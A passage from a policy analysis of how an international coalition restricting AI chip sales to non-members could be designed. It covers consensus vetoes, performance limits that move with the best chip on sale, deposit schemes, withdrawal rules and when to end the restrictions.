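An agreement could require a member to get every other member's approval before selling chips to a non-party. If five other members each approved half of all requests, independently, all five would approve only about 3% of them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could veto an approval by the technical body. Each would have a reason to stop the other from rewarding friendly countries with chips.

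Coalition members might trade approvals for chip sales to countries outside the agreement, as Western countries did when they asked for thousands of exceptions a year to the Cold War embargo. For example, the United States could let Huawei sell to one such country if China let Nvidia sell to another.

Requiring consensus also makes the rules harder to tighten. In the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits on training and on unmonitored chip clusters in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A supplier that opposed the change would need to persuade only one Council member to block it. The Council must also agree before acting against a violation, so the United States and China could presumably each block a penalty against itself, which would make penalties weakest for the country with the largest chip companies.

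### Thresholds that move by themselves

A formula could replace repeated negotiations over how far to raise the limit on chip performance. Suppose the coalition bars non-parties from buying any chip with more than a quarter of the computing power of the best one on general sale. If the best chip has a TPP of 40,000, the limit is 10,000, and non-parties cannot buy an H200, which has about 15,800. If the best chips double in power over two years, the limit rises to 20,000, and non-parties can buy the H200 without anyone having to lobby for the change.

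Raising the limit suits a coalition that mainly wants to stay ahead. It is much less suitable for one that wants to prevent dangerous training anywhere, because developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, or nine over two years. A chip at the new limit also has twice the computing power of one at the old limit, so it could do about 18 times as much useful training. To prevent dangerous training, the coalition would have to lower the limit over time, which would extend the controls to ordinary products and increase the commercial loss.

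### Payments and deposits

Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a similar problem in climate agreements, where members threaten to stop trading with free riders. In their numerical examples, the threat would sometimes hold a global agreement together if countries believed it, but it is not credible. Payments between members can make it credible in some of these cases. In other examples, the embargo is unnecessary, does not work or makes matters worse. Their model is of fuel markets, so it cannot show how often payments would keep a chip coalition together.

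A promise to compensate can also be time-inconsistent. The payments would be largest in a slump, when members had less tax revenue. And a government that already had its partners' cooperation would be tempted to pay late or dispute the claim. Members could avoid this by paying in advance.

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes something similar for climate policy, in which countries pay into a common fund and get refunds according to how much they cut their emissions. A chip coalition could hold deposits and return them gradually to members that kept refusing to sell to outsiders. In the slump described earlier, the member was $4 billion better off selling, so a $4 billion deposit would be just enough to deter it. But somebody would have to decide that the member had broken the rules, and governments might not agree to deposit that much.

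### Refusal that ends when a country joins

If a country can buy chips as soon as it joins the agreement and passes inspection, a supplier such as Nvidia could win back that customer by pressing either the coalition for a waiver or the country to join. Persuading the country to join might be easier, and Nvidia's lobbying would then help the coalition. This works only if waivers are hard to get, since a company will choose the easier option.

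Suppliers would also want inspections to be quick and undemanding. A government might join only to get the chips, then break the rules or leave once it had enough. Scher and colleagues' draft tries to prevent this by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the country must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country that leaves in order to use its chips is unlikely to give them up or disable them willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to continue its nuclear programme.

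### When the refusal has stopped being useful

Strict laws and a consensus rule make it hard for a coalition to stop refusing chips, even when it has good reason to stop. If a non-party learns to make enough good chips of its own, as in year 12 of the example, the refusal keeps reducing the coalition's suppliers' sales without making anyone safer. This could continue for years, and the coalition's members might lose patience with the useful restrictions as well.

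An expiry date would force members to reconsider, but the non-party would know how long it had to wait. A better rule would use the foreign-availability test from the old computer controls and end the refusal of a particular product once independent inspectors found that it met the test. Suppliers would have a reason to exaggerate foreign competition, so the inspectors should look for actual sales and not rely on the companies' forecasts.
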